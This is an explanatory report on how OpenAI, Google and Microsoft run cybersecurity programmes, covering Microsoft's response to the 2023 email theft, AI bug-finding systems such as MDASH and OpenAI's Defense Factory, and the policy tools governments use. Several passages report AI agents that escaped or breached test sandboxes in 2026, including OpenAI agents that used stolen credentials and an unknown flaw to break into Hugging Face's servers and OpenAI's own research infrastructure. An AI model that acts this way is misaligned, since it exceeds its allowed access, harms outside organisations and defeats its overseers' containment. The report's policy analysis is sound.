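# Cybersecurity programmes at OpenAI, Google and Microsoft, and how they respond to government policy

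## The companies, the security tasks and the policy tools

An AI developer's cybersecurity programme consists of the teams, rules and tools it uses to protect its own systems and products, guard its unreleased models, and try to keep its models from doing damage on other people's computers. OpenAI, Google and Microsoft each run one, and all three also look for flaws in software that other organisations wrote. National governments, US states and the European Union (EU) make policy on this work. They have different powers and sometimes work against each other.

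### Basic terms

A vulnerability is a flaw in software, or in how it is set up, that lets someone do what they should not be able to do. In *The Defender's Window*, an essay from about August 2026, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described asking one of the company's AI products to check his personal website, a simple static page. It found 13 issues in about 15 minutes. These included a setting that would have let attackers forge emails from him and an insecure version of jQuery, a common code library. Brockman thought many of the issues were harmless on their own, but he could imagine an attacker chaining them with others.

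A patch is a change to software that closes a vulnerability. The usual patch for an insecure version of jQuery is a newer version, though Brockman's AI tool removed the library instead, which also closes the vulnerability. A zero-day is a vulnerability that the software's maker does not know about or has not fixed, so users have no patch to install. In July 2026, an OpenAI model used stolen credentials and a previously unknown flaw to get into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

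Coordinated vulnerability disclosure is the practice of privately reporting a software flaw to the software's maker before publishing it, under agreed rules. For example, a researcher who finds a flaw in a web browser might report it to the browser's maker and allow 90 days for a patch before describing the flaw publicly.

Model weights are the numbers that an AI model learns in training. *Securing AI Model Weights*, by the US research institute RAND, describes them as the parameters that encode the core intelligence of an AI. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model, given enough hardware. People do this legally when they download an open model from Hugging Face. A thief who copied the weights of a secret model could also run it, without the company's filters and monitoring.

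An agent is an AI model that carries out a task over many steps using software tools. Brockman's agent did this when it opened a control panel in his browser and repaired the settings by clicking through them. Companies test agents in a sandbox, a set of computers with no route to the outside world, where an agent can attack practice targets without hurting anyone. The isolation depends on correct configuration. On 30 July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that three of its Claude models had breached real organisations during hacking tests because a mistake had left the supposedly sealed environments with live internet access, according to Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026).

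### Where the companies start from

Microsoft sells the Windows operating system, office software and the Azure cloud. Governments run much of their daily business on these products, so a flaw in one can leave a ministry vulnerable. Microsoft had decades of experience issuing patches and working with outside researchers and government customers before it had AI models to protect. It has published its patches on a fixed day each month since 2003.

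Google is also a software and cloud company, and it includes a large AI laboratory, Google DeepMind. Google and DeepMind have separate heads of security, Kotsovinos and Flynn respectively, who together wrote *How we're securing the AI frontier* (2025). Much of what they announced extended Google's existing security practices to AI. Google already ran bug bounties, which are standing offers to pay outsiders who report qualifying flaws, and had paid over $430,000 for AI-related reports. It now created a separate bounty programme for AI, with a single set of rules.

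OpenAI had to build a security department while the company was growing, and could not borrow one from an existing software business as DeepMind could from Google. Matt Knight joined in 2020 as its first security hire, when OpenAI was still a small research laboratory preparing to launch GPT-3 (Storyboard18, 2026). In OpenSSF's *What's in the SOSS?* (2024), a podcast on open-source security, Knight said he had been building the security, privacy and IT programmes since he joined. By the time he left in January 2026, hundreds of millions of people used the company's products.

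These histories affect which rules matter most to each company. A law about software products affects Microsoft and Google most, because their software is far more widely used at work and on phones. A law based on how much computing power was used to train a model is more likely to cover OpenAI and Google than Microsoft, which for years built its AI products largely on OpenAI's models.

### What a programme has to do

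A cybersecurity programme at one of these companies has six tasks: defending the company's own systems, fixing its products, reporting flaws in other people's software, guarding unreleased models, containing its own AI agents, and limiting misuse of models that can hack. The same staff often handle several of these tasks, and increasingly the same AI models do too, but the tasks fail in different ways.

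Like any large firm, these companies have to protect their own accounts, networks and servers and respond to security alerts. Brockman wrote that at OpenAI, AI now sorts almost all initial alerts before a human looks at them, while people remain responsible for the decisions with the largest consequences. OpenAI also tries to design its systems so that several independent controls would have to fail together to cause a catastrophe.

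Fixing products means finding and closing flaws in what customers use, ideally before release. OpenAI uses its coding tool, Codex, to check changes to its own code for vulnerabilities before they ship. Outsiders report some of the flaws missed before release, but a company has to decide which reports qualify for a bounty. Google asks people to report bad content from its AI models through a feedback button in the product, because its safety teams need details such as the model version to diagnose the problem. It pays bounties only for security flaws and certain kinds of abuse.

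The companies also work on finding and fixing flaws in other people's software. Kotsovinos and Flynn reported that Google's AI-based tools had found zero-days in widely used, well-tested programs, and they expected humans alone to struggle to keep up with the discoveries. Their answer was CodeMender, an agent that traces a flaw to its root cause and writes a patch, which other agents criticise before a human approves it. OpenAI had a comparable agent, Aardvark, in private testing by December 2025. This task is awkward because the company that finds a flaw can propose a patch but cannot make the software's maintainers adopt it.

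Protecting unreleased models mostly means preventing theft of their weights, including by employees. This work differs from product security in that a company cannot retrieve a copied model, whereas it can patch a server after a break-in.

Containing agents is the newest task. Traditional security assumes that attackers are outside the organisation. In the July incident, by Brockman's account, a group of agents got into OpenAI's own research infrastructure as well as Hugging Face's production systems, and he conceded that the company had underestimated what its models could do in the real world. Google had set out three principles for agents the previous October: each should have a well-defined human controller, carefully limited powers and observable actions. These are sensible design rules, but they don't measure how well any agent is contained.

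Limiting misuse is hard because attackers and defenders use much the same knowledge. OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (2025) reported that its models' score on capture-the-flag challenges, which are practice hacking puzzles, had risen from 27% in August 2025 to 76% that November. The company began planning as though each new model might be able to build working zero-day attacks on well-defended systems, or meaningfully help with stealthy intrusions into companies and industrial plants. The measures it described were training models to refuse clearly abusive requests, monitoring use, and giving vetted defenders access to abilities that the public does not get. OpenAI admitted that no system could prevent all misuse without badly hurting defensive work.

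The tasks also conflict with each other. Testers have to let a model try to hack to learn whether it can, and a model that is better at hacking needs a stronger sandbox to contain it.

### What governments can use

Governments have roughly six tools, ranging from an invitation to a court order. They can reasonably be ranked by legal force, but that ranking is a poor guide to their effect, because a big customer's contract terms may influence a company more than a law with small fines.

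An invited commitment is the weakest policy tool. The clearest current example is Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026 and the Federal Register published as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It provides for a voluntary framework in which developers can give the government access to their strongest hacking-capable models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get them. It also provides for a clearinghouse, voluntary for industry, to coordinate finding software flaws and distributing patches. Nobody can enforce participation, and the order expressly rules out reading it as a licensing scheme. In July 2023, an earlier administration secured similar pledges from seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Microsoft, to protect unreleased model weights and make it easier for outsiders to report flaws.

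Purchasing conditions bind only companies that want to sell to the government. The standard example is FedRAMP, the US government's security authorisation programme for cloud services. A provider has to meet its requirements, including those on fixing vulnerabilities, for federal agencies to use the service. The government enforces these requirements as a customer, by withholding or withdrawing authorisation.

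*California SB 53* (2025) requires large developers of frontier models (those at or near the highest capability available) to publish a safety framework that covers, among other things, how they secure unreleased weights. Developers choose most of the content, but they must comply with what they publish, so any promise in the framework is enforceable. Only the state's Attorney General can sue, for up to $1 million per violation. The duty applies to companies with yearly revenue above $500 million, so the penalty for one violation is less than 0.2% of a covered company's yearly revenue.

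A duty to report requires companies to notify an authority, rather than the public, by a deadline. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers selling in the EU have had to send an early warning within 24 hours of learning that a vulnerability in their product is being actively exploited, according to the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* page. "Actively exploited" means that attackers have used the flaw in a real attack. TechTarget explains that routine bugs and flaws patched before anyone used them do not count. National market surveillance authorities enforce the Act, according to Cyber Exchange's *From Across the Channel*.

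Product requirements go further by setting conditions on what is sold. The main requirements of the same Act, on how manufacturers design, develop and maintain their products, apply from 11 December 2027. The EU's AI Act already sets such requirements for AI models, and the Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce them against providers since 2 August 2026. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reported that providers of the most advanced models must address risks that include cyber offence and loss of control, and that the Office can demand documents, run its own evaluations, order corrections and issue fines. According to the European Commission's *Recital 114* page, which gives part of the Act's reasoning, these providers must also ensure an "adequate level of cybersecurity protection".

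The fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, which makes them a much greater threat than California's. Edwin Weijdema, a technology chief at the data-backup company Veeam, told Help Net Security that the bigger risk was probably an order to stop using a system until its compliance could be proven. In late August the AI Office sent its first binding requests for information, including one set about how providers protect their models against physical, human and AI-related risks, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. It is unclear whether the office has enough staff to assess the answers. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) put the staff of its evaluation unit at 36.

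Lawsuits come last because a judge can order a named company to change what it does. They don't require a special AI statute, but they are usually filed after the damage is done. Fifteen US states first jointly demanded that OpenAI explain the Hugging Face breach, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026. Attorney General Rob Bonta argues that the company's conduct was a public nuisance and broke the state's law against unfair or fraudulent business practices, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). He wants the court to order changes and take away profits from the disputed practices. An OpenAI spokesperson quoted by the Associated Press said the suit appears to single out the company over a problem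 every major AI laboratory has identified.

California's rules stand for now, but how long the state tools last depends partly on the federal government. In the year to late November 2026, the main federal attempts to override state AI laws were an executive order, a White House framework and a proposed agency statement, none of them a statute, as Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) pointed out. The leading bill in Congress, the FRONTIER Act, would have barred states from imposing new obligations on developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. Its Democratic sponsor is reworking it to displace only the less stringent state laws, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

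The table shows how these tools apply to each task. "Binding" means that an authority can act against a company that falls short, "promise" means that a government has only invited companies to act, and a dash means that none of the instruments named above clearly covers the task. Some of the binding rules are limited in scope. California's reporting duty covers stolen weights only if someone dies or is injured. The AI Act applies to models that a company puts on the EU market, so it may not cover a model kept for internal use. California's definition of catastrophic risk includes cyberattacks that a model commits without meaningful human oversight, but excludes hacking by a person with a model's help.

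| Task | Invited commitment | Purchasing condition | Duty to publish | Duty to report | Product requirement | Lawsuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defend own systems | – | Binding for sellers | – | – | – | – |
| Fix own products | Promise | Binding for sellers | – | Binding | Binding from December 2027 | – |
| Report flaws in others' software | Promise | – | – | – | – | – |
| Guard unreleased models | Promise | – | Binding | Binding, narrow | Binding in part | – |
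| Contain own agents | – | – | Binding | Binding, narrow | Binding in part | Pending |
| Limit misuse of models that can hack | Promise | – | – | – | Binding | – |

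## How the companies organise and run their security teams

Microsoft has published more about how it runs security than Google or OpenAI, partly because a US government board told it to. The board was investigating a 2023 theft of officials' email, and Microsoft set up much of its present security structure after that theft.

### The 2023 email theft and the review board

In May 2023 a hacking group that Microsoft calls Storm-0558, and links to China, began reading US officials' mail on Microsoft's cloud email service. The group had obtained one of Microsoft's signing keys. When someone logs in, Microsoft's servers issue a token, a small piece of data that identifies the user to other servers, and use a signing key to mark it as genuine. A thief with the key can forge tokens for other people's accounts without their passwords. This key should have worked only for consumer accounts, but a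 flaw in Microsoft's software allowed it to open business and government mailboxes too.

The victims included the commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, and the ambassador to China, Nicholas Burns. The State Department alone lost about 60,000 emails. The department discovered the theft using detailed access logs, for which Microsoft charged extra, and alerted Microsoft, which had not known of the break-in.

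The Cyber Safety Review Board investigated the theft. The Biden administration had set up the board in 2022 to study major hacks, much as accident investigators study plane crashes. Its members came from government and private companies, and it could not compel evidence or punish anyone. In its report, which the Department of Homeland Security released in April 2024, the board concluded that the theft was preventable and that Microsoft's security culture was inadequate. Microsoft still did not know how the hackers had got the key. It had published a probable explanation in September 2023, told the board in November that the explanation was inaccurate, and corrected it publicly only in March 2024.

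The board wanted Microsoft's chief executive and directors to lead a change in the company's culture and publish a plan with dates. It also asked Microsoft to consider holding back new cloud features until security had improved substantially. It recommended that all cloud providers modernise the systems that issue and check credentials, give customers basic security logs at no extra charge, and be more open about incidents. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, told a House committee that June that 16 of the board's 25 recommendations applied to Microsoft, and accepted responsibility for every failing the board had identified.

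### Microsoft's Secure Future Initiative

Microsoft had already started a company-wide security overhaul, the Secure Future Initiative (SFI), in November 2023. It expanded the programme in May 2024 to include the board's recommendations. According to TechTarget's *Microsoft issues first Secure Future Initiative report*, the initiative has six pillars: identities and secrets, the separation of tenants (walled-off areas of the cloud) and production systems, networks, the systems engineers use to build software, threat detection, and the speed of response. Microsoft has set 28 objectives under these pillars.

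Microsoft's chief information security officer (CISO) is Igor Tsyganskiy, who had been at the company for four months when he took over from Bret Arsenault, according to SecurityWeek's *Microsoft Hires New CISO in Major Security Shakeup*. Two operating CISOs now report to him, and one of them, Geoff Belknap, covers core infrastructure and corporate applications, according to SecurityWeek's *Microsoft Names New Operating CISOs in Strategic Move to Strengthen Cyberdefense*.

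Microsoft has also placed deputy CISOs in its engineering divisions and main security functions. Computer Weekly reported that they work through a Cybersecurity Governance Council responsible for the company's overall risk, defence and compliance. By April 2025 there were 14 deputies, and each had listed and ranked the risks in their own area. Microsoft's *November 2025 SFI Progress Report* (2025) lists three more deputy functions, for suppliers, for business functions such as marketing and finance, and for compliance with EU cybersecurity law. The last is a direct response to government policy, as it makes a senior person at Microsoft responsible for meeting European rules.

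Some deputy CISOs also run engineering. Microsoft has introduced Mark Russinovich, for example, as both chief technology officer and deputy CISO of Azure. He has the authority to get a flaw fixed, but he is responsible both for delivering the product and for raising security objections to it.

Every Microsoft employee now has a security goal that counts in performance reviews. Microsoft announced in May 2024 that part of senior leaders' pay would depend on progress with its security plan. When the scheme began, the senior leadership team reviewed that progress weekly, according to Computer Weekly. By April 2025 these reviews were "biweekly" and the board of directors reviewed progress quarterly, according to Campus Technology's *Microsoft Announces Security Advancements* (2025).

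The table sets the board's main recommendations against Microsoft's actions.

| The board's recommendation | What Microsoft has done | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Chief executive and directors lead the change and publish a dated plan | Regular reviews by leaders and directors; public grades for the objectives | The public summaries give few target dates |
| Consider delaying new features | The equivalent of 34,000 engineers working full-time on security for 11 months | Whether any features waited |
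| Modernise credential systems | Signing keys moved into dedicated hardware; one hardened code library checks 90% of identity tokens for Microsoft's own apps | The other 10%, and how the hackers got the key |
| Give customers basic logs free | More logs included in standard subscriptions | Whether customers use them |
| Be more open about incidents | New procedures for telling customers | How fast and accurate the notices are |

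The change to signing keys deals most directly with the 2023 theft. Microsoft now replaces the keys automatically and keeps them in hardware security modules, which let software use a key without reading it out. It has also moved the service that signs consumer tokens onto more isolated virtual machines. Microsoft's *Securing our future* (2025) described these changes as protections against the routes the company "suspects" the hackers took, which means Microsoft made them without knowing which route the hackers had used.

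The review board never publicly assessed any of this work, so Microsoft has assessed its own response to the recommendations. In January 2025 the Department of Homeland Security dismissed all the board's members, along with those of the department's other advisory committees, while the board was investigating Chinese break-ins at American telephone companies.

Those grades have moved slowly. In April 2025 Microsoft reported that five objectives were nearing completion and 11 had made significant progress. In November the numbers were five and 12. Microsoft's *July 2026 SFI progress report* (2026) listed three objectives at their target state, three nearing completion and 12 with significant progress. The number with at least significant progress rose from 16 to 18 in 15 months. If the total is still 28, ten objectives remained below that grade more than two years after the board's report.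 These figures suggest that the programme is not close to finished, although broad grades can hide movement within a category and Microsoft may have made some targets harder.

Microsoft also publishes more specific figures, many of which measure effort, such as the engineers' time and course completion. By November 2025, 95% of employees had completed a course on AI-powered attacks, which is weak evidence that they would recognise such an attack.

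Other figures measure protections in place. According to Microsoft's *Securing our future* (2026), by July 2026 phishing-resistant multifactor authentication, which is designed to stop fake websites from capturing logins, covered 99.97% of pairs of users and devices. The company had also shut down 1.4 million unused apps and cut off public access to more than 732,000 resources. Attackers exploit forgotten apps and exposed storage, so these changes probably reduced risk. The trend is harder to see because the measures change. The April 2025 figure for the same login method was 92%, but that was a share of employee productivity accounts, not of pairs of users and devices.

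Few of the figures measure results. The best is from April 2025, when Microsoft reported that it had dealt with 73% of cloud vulnerabilities within a newly shortened deadline. In July 2026 it reported fixing more than 550,000 serious vulnerabilities in open-source components, but that number means little without figures for how many were left or how long they had been open. Neither summary gives the number of successful break-ins, which is the result the review board cared about.

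Microsoft changed its security leadership again in February 2026, when Hayete Gallot replaced Charlie Bell, who had run the initiative from the start, as head of the security division. Bell moved to a job overseeing engineering quality, and both report to the chief executive, Satya Nadella (Ticong, 2026, *Microsoft Overhauls Security Leadership as AI Expands Enterprise Attack Surface*). By July, Gallot had replaced several of Bell's senior executives and cut hundreds of roles, according to a report by The Information summarised in NDTV's *Top Microsoft Executives Replaced In Major AI Overhaul*. Microsoft declined to comment. Gallot is reportedly giving priority to AI security products, so the division's job includes increasing sales as well as protecting Microsoft.

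### MDASH

One of those products is MDASH, a system of AI agents that searches source code for vulnerabilities. Microsoft introduced it in *Defense at AI speed* (May 2026), uses it on its own software, including Windows, and is testing it with a few customers. A government competition helped to produce MDASH, since several of its builders came from Team Atlanta, which won the $29.5 million AI Cyber Challenge held by DARPA, the US military's research agency.

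MDASH works in five stages. It first indexes the code and analyses past changes to map where an attacker could get in. Specialised agents then examine those places and record suspected flaws with evidence. A second group of agents generates arguments for and against each suspected flaw, especially over whether an attacker could reach it. The system then merges duplicates. Finally, it builds an input that should trigger the flaw and runs the program on it, because a failure in the predicted way is much stronger evidence than a plausible description.

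MDASH contains more than 100 agents and uses several AI models. If one model flags a flaw and another cannot refute it, MDASH gives the finding more weight. Microsoft's engineers can also add plugins with knowledge of Windows that no public model would have learned. False alarms matter because each finding takes up the time of the team that owns the code.

A flaw in the Windows service that sets up encrypted network connections shows the kind of reasoning involved. When the service copied a certain record, it copied the address of a block of memory but not the block itself. Two parts of the program then held the same address, and each released the block when it finished. Releasing memory twice can let an attacker corrupt a program and take it over. On machines configured to accept these connections, an attacker could trigger the error with two network packets and no password. The relevant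 code was spread across six files, and the strongest sign of a mistake was that the same operation was done correctly elsewhere in the code.

This was one of 16 Windows vulnerabilities that Microsoft credited to MDASH in May, four of them critical. Microsoft presented all 16 as May patches, though it had patched at least two in April. In June it listed ten more, including two that scored 9.8 out of 10 for severity, according to Microsoft's *Beyond the benchmark* (2026). By then teams working on Windows, Azure and identity systems were running MDASH alongside their ordinary reviews. These patches are the best evidence that MDASH works, because each flaw has a CVE identifier (a number in the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities) and customers received the fix, but they don't show how many flaws MDASH misses.

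Microsoft has tried to measure that in three ways. It first ran MDASH on a sample driver used in job interviews, which contained 21 planted flaws. The system found all 21 with no false alarms. Microsoft had never published the driver, so no model could have memorised the answers. However, the planted flaws were probably easier to find than accidental ones in Windows.

Microsoft then ran MDASH on old versions of two Windows components. It found 96% of 28 known flaws in one and all seven in the other. Microsoft cautioned that these results do not predict how many future flaws the system will find. Another reason for caution is that the agents' designers had studied past vulnerabilities and their patches, which may have included some of the flaws in the test.

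CyberGym, the third test, is a public benchmark of 1,507 real vulnerabilities in open-source software. MDASH scored 88.45% in May, the top published result at that time, and 96.5% in June after Microsoft rebuilt the system. However, CyberGym gives the system a description of each flaw, so it mostly tests reproducing known problems, which is easier than finding unknown ones. The June score also counts any crash, even one caused by a flaw other than the target.

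MDASH failed 52 tasks in June. It missed the flaw altogether in eight, wrongly dismissed it in ten, and could not produce a working trigger in the other 34, often because the program accepted only complicated file formats such as fonts or video. Different combinations of newer models then solved between 19 and 23 of the 52. Microsoft says that proving flaws is also the main bottleneck in real use, so engineers will still face many suspected flaws that nobody has confirmed.

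In July 2026 Microsoft described a second system that analyses a cloud service's configuration, identities and network as well as its code. It is meant to find attacks that combine several small weaknesses, which a code scanner would miss. Microsoft's engineers confirmed more than 90% of its findings.

### Google

In January 2010, Google disclosed that hackers in China had entered its network and stolen intellectual property. In response, it spent the following years rebuilding internal access so that being on the office network no longer gave a computer special trust.

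Google divides responsibility for security along the lines of its business. In October 2025, Kotsovinos held the security post for the wider company and Flynn held the one for Google DeepMind. Google Cloud has its own CISO, who handles the infrastructure that outside customers rent and those customers' concerns. This split puts a security chief inside the laboratory that trains the models. It also means that a weakness in shared infrastructure can involve three sets of managers.

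The Google Threat Intelligence Group studies attackers. It combines Google's Threat Analysis Group, which tracks government-backed hackers, with analysts from Mandiant, a security firm that Google bought in 2022. Sandra Joyce led it in 2025. Google uses the group's findings to warn users and improve its products' defences, and publishes some of them. For example, the group counted 75 zero-days that attackers used in 2024 across all makers' software. The count is useful evidence about the threat, but it does not measure how well Google protects itself. Google has no regular scorecard like Microsoft's for judging its internal programme.

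### OpenAI's security and safety staff

OpenAI has reorganised more often than Google or Microsoft, and news reports sometimes treat groups with different jobs as one. Security staff keep intruders out of the company's systems. Safety staff study what its models can do and try to make them behave acceptably. Two other groups deal with hacking but belong to neither the security nor the safety staff.

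| Group | Main job | Leaders named in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Security | Protect OpenAI's accounts, code, networks and models | Dane Stuckey |
| Safety | Assess models' dangerous abilities and build safeguards | Saachi Jain, under Mia Glaese |
| Cyber | Help others to secure their software, and sell security products | Clint Gibler and Mike Aiello |
| User safety operations | Enforce the rules when customers misuse models | – |

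Dane Stuckey joined OpenAI from the data company Palantir in October 2024 as chief information security officer (CISO). He shared the title with Matt Knight, OpenAI's first security hire, who had been promoted to it a month earlier, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI brings on security executive Dane Stuckey from Palantir*. Stuckey became the only CISO when Knight left in January 2026. Paul Nakasone, a retired general and former head of the National Security Agency, joined OpenAI's board of directors and its Safety and Security Committee in June 2024 (OpenAI, 2024).

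Gibler, who writes a security newsletter, announced in June 2026 that he had joined OpenAI to lead its "Cyber efforts". Aiello, a former security chief at Goldman Sachs, joined with him. In tl;dr sec's *I've Joined OpenAI, fwd:cloudsec, AWS Well Architected Supply Chain Security*, Gibler said he was drawn by the chance to secure the world's software, which is a different task from guarding OpenAI's own. OpenAI has since expanded the commercial side, hiring Graham Seamans from SpaceX in October to lead sales for its cybersecurity business, according to *OpenAI poaches another SpaceX sales lead for cybersecurity business* (Arroyo, 2026).

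OpenAI's user safety operations are part of its trust and safety department. The company's job advertisement for a *Cyber Operations Lead, Critical Harm Operations* describes turning policy on cyber misuse into standards for reviewers and safe automation.

The safety teams changed most. In July 2026 OpenAI merged them into its research organisation under Glaese, the head of alignment, who became vice president of research and safety. Johannes Heidecke left as head of safety systems, and Jain became interim head. In a memo reported in PYMNTS's *OpenAI Safety Boss Resigns in Latest Executive Departure* (2026), chief research officer Mark Chen said that faster training and shorter release cycles had made safety work harder to coordinate. Chen also wanted safety staff to influence models earlier. This is reasonable, but the people who might need to delay a model now report to an executive who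 is also responsible for research.

In August the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team at the end of July. The team assessed whether models posed catastrophic risks, including from hacking, and designed ways to contain them. Its head, Dylan Scandinaro, who had joined from Anthropic in February, moved to work on AI that improves itself. OpenAI denied the report. A spokesperson said the team still existed and that its research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement all reported to Jain.

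The dispute is partly about wording. The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) noted that nobody contested the arrangement itself, in which senior staff in existing teams handle separate risks. Specialists who work alongside engineers may have more influence than a central team whose warnings people ignore. However, a central team can see how several risks are related, and outsiders know whom to hold responsible.

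On the same day as the denial, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) disclosed preliminary evidence that an upcoming model, Astra, might reach the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity in the company's rules for dangerous models.

The division between security and safety also matters when a safety team tests a model that can hack, because one group may be responsible for the test and another for the sandbox around it. Two employees warned executives that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during such tests, months before agents escaped from one of the tests and attacked Hugging Face. Executives replied that the tests had to proceed quickly so the models could be released on time, according to a New York Times article reprinted by DT Next as *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security*. The article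 discloses that the Times is suing OpenAI over copyright, but the Times had seen the messages.

Reuters also reported that OpenAI had not regularly reviewed the security of internal tools such as sandboxes, which researchers often modified. Its sources were three people quoted in NDTV's *OpenAI Employees Warned About Operational Security Lapses For Years*. OpenAI told Reuters that it now reviews these tools regularly and invests heavily in security.

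Employees told the Times that Stuckey and Brockman, OpenAI's president, make many of the daily decisions about security, while chief executive Sam Altman is not closely involved. Thibault Sottiaux, who oversees product development, recently took charge of an initiative to secure internal systems. In August he moved a quarter of OpenAI's production engineers to work on security infrastructure, one of Reuters' sources said. A product chief can reassign engineers in ways a CISO usually can't. But if the same executives must also release products, security will depend on how they balance the two.

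### OpenAI's Defense Factory

OpenAI's Defense Factory is a continuous process in which AI agents find, check and fix vulnerabilities in the company's own systems. It grew out of an internal "code red" in 2026, a sprint for which OpenAI mobilised more than 250 people from its security, applied and research teams to examine over 100 service areas. The company told staff that the sprint took precedence over everything except critical business operations.

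The first step is an inventory. Agents compare cloud records, software settings and lists of responsible teams to work out what OpenAI runs, which parts face the internet and who owns them. Staff began making repairs before the inventory was complete, and closed 53 urgent or high-priority issues on the first day.

In the discovery step, agents scan code for routes an attacker could take and add the results to existing vulnerability reports. OpenAI identified 37% of the resulting findings as duplicates. The agents' severity ratings were also too broad at first and varied with the wording of their instructions. Staff had to write a stable scoring guide, check samples by hand and stop sending findings to engineers until the sorting improved. Brockman has written that OpenAI wants to avoid simply producing more findings for people to check.

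Validation separates real flaws from suspicions. Agents build a temporary, isolated copy of a service and try to make the flaw occur. OpenAI reproduced 19.5% of findings this way and reported a false-positive rate of 0.81% after the tests. That rate is impressively low, but it does not count real flaws that the tests missed. Some of the findings that did not reproduce may be real flaws in services that the agents could not set up correctly. OpenAI has worked on telling a failed reproduction from a failed test, and it keeps inconclusive results on file, but it has not published an estimate of how many real flaws it rejects or leaves unresolved.

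Agents then assign each confirmed flaw to a team so that it doesn't go unpatched for lack of an owner. People handle unclear cases. Teams accepted 90.6% of these assignments after OpenAI improved its ownership records.

OpenAI's Codex wrote the patches. Agents tested them against running copies of the service to check that the flaw was gone and normal functions still worked. People review consequential changes before OpenAI deploys them. OpenAI later had to undo 0.53% of the fixes. This rate is mainly evidence that the patches did not break things, since a harmless patch that fails to fix the flaw could stay in place indefinitely.

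A final retest of the live system should catch such patches. This part of the process is less complete than OpenAI's diagram of a continuous loop suggests, and the company's published workflow still describes the retest as a "proposed" addition. During the sprint, staff found that some patches accepted into the code had not reached all the company's machines. OpenAI expanded its checks after a small trial, but did not let the system reopen cases automatically while the company worked out how to allow for slow deployments.

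OpenAI's *Defense Factory playbook* advises other organisations to measure the share of their systems that agents can test, whether deployed fixes close exposures faster, and how much money and staff time the work takes. These measures are better than most of those OpenAI has published about itself. It has not given the total number of findings, the share of its systems that agents could test, the time from discovery to repair or the cost. Without the total, the percentages could describe hundreds of flaws or many thousands. The numbers of people and service areas measure effort, and the 53 closed issues measure results for only one day. The playbook also promotes OpenAI's own security tools, so the company has a commercial reason to present the sprint as a success.

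### Who checks from outside

Since the review board was dismissed, outsiders have mostly had to judge Microsoft by its patches, its incidents and what its executives tell reporters. When Geller (2026) examined the overhaul that September in *Accountability, oversight and AI*, the claim that it was producing results again came from company leaders.

Members of Congress have tried to oversee OpenAI by writing to it. In August 2026, Representative Greg Casar asked the company for the logs of several incidents involving its models. OpenAI replied on 31 August but did not provide the logs. Two days later, Casar (2026) called the reply insufficient and said it revealed improper sandboxing and flawed security practices. The exchange yielded some information, but a letter from one member cannot force a company to hand over logs.

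In July 2026 three researchers at the security firm Hacktron used an Anthropic model to break into OpenAI employees' ChatGPT accounts, and from there reached internal systems that included the main code repository. Because the break-in tested OpenAI's defences directly, it is better evidence about them at that time than any training or coverage figure. But a single break-in can't show whether the work that followed has helped, or how hard the next one would be.

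On 3 November OpenAI announced that researchers from Cathedral Systems, a startup that had recently broken into Anthropic's systems, would use OpenAI's models to test OpenAI's defences during the next security sprint. In the announcement, reproduced in Mediafax's *OpenAI, avertizată ani la rând de propriii angajați. Problemele de securitate dezvăluite* (2026), OpenAI did not promise to publish Cathedral's findings.

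## Security conditions in government contracts and pledges

Governments buy so much software and cloud computing that their security conditions can change how companies work. These conditions differ mainly in what evidence a supplier must provide and who checks it. The US government's conditions range from FedRAMP, under which outside assessors test a cloud service, to the Secure by Design pledge, which nobody checks.

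### Cloud authorisation under FedRAMP

The White House created FedRAMP in 2011 so that agencies could share one security assessment of a cloud service instead of each doing its own. A provider first writes a security plan describing the service and how it meets a standard list of controls on matters such as logins, encryption and staff screening. The list is longer for more sensitive data. An accredited assessor then tests the service. An agency official reads the results and decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable, and other agencies can rely on the same evidence.

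After approval, providers have traditionally had to scan their systems every month, report the flaws they find and fix the most serious within 30 days. If a provider falls behind, an agency can demand a repair plan, or suspend or withdraw its approval. In 2025 FedRAMP began replacing much of the paperwork with automated checks.

The provider chooses and pays its assessor, which gives the assessor a reason to be lenient. The assessor also works from a plan that the provider wrote, so a misleading omission can go undetected.

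AI models go through the same process. In June 2025, Anthropic's Claude received approval at FedRAMP's High level and at the Defense Department's equivalent levels, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). These are the highest certifications for unclassified data. They are good evidence about the cloud systems that host the model, such as who can log in and where data goes, but much weaker evidence about what the model will do.

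### The secure-software attestation

In 2020 hackers hid malicious code in an update to SolarWinds network software, and US agencies installed the update. President Biden responded in May 2021 with Executive Order 14028, which led the government to ask suppliers how they wrote their software. In 2022 the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which sets rules for federal agencies, told them to obtain a signed statement from the producer before using certain software.

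CISA, the US civilian cybersecurity agency, published a common form for these statements in 2024. The signer attested that the company built its software in secure environments, tracked where its components came from, checked for vulnerabilities and gave outsiders a way to report them. A company that could not attest to every practice could submit a plan for adopting the rest. A knowingly false statement could lead to prosecution.

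But nobody routinely checked the forms. In January 2025, in his last week in office, President Biden ordered changes that would have required suppliers to send CISA supporting evidence and the government to publish the results of CISA's checks. President Trump removed those provisions that June in Executive Order 14306.

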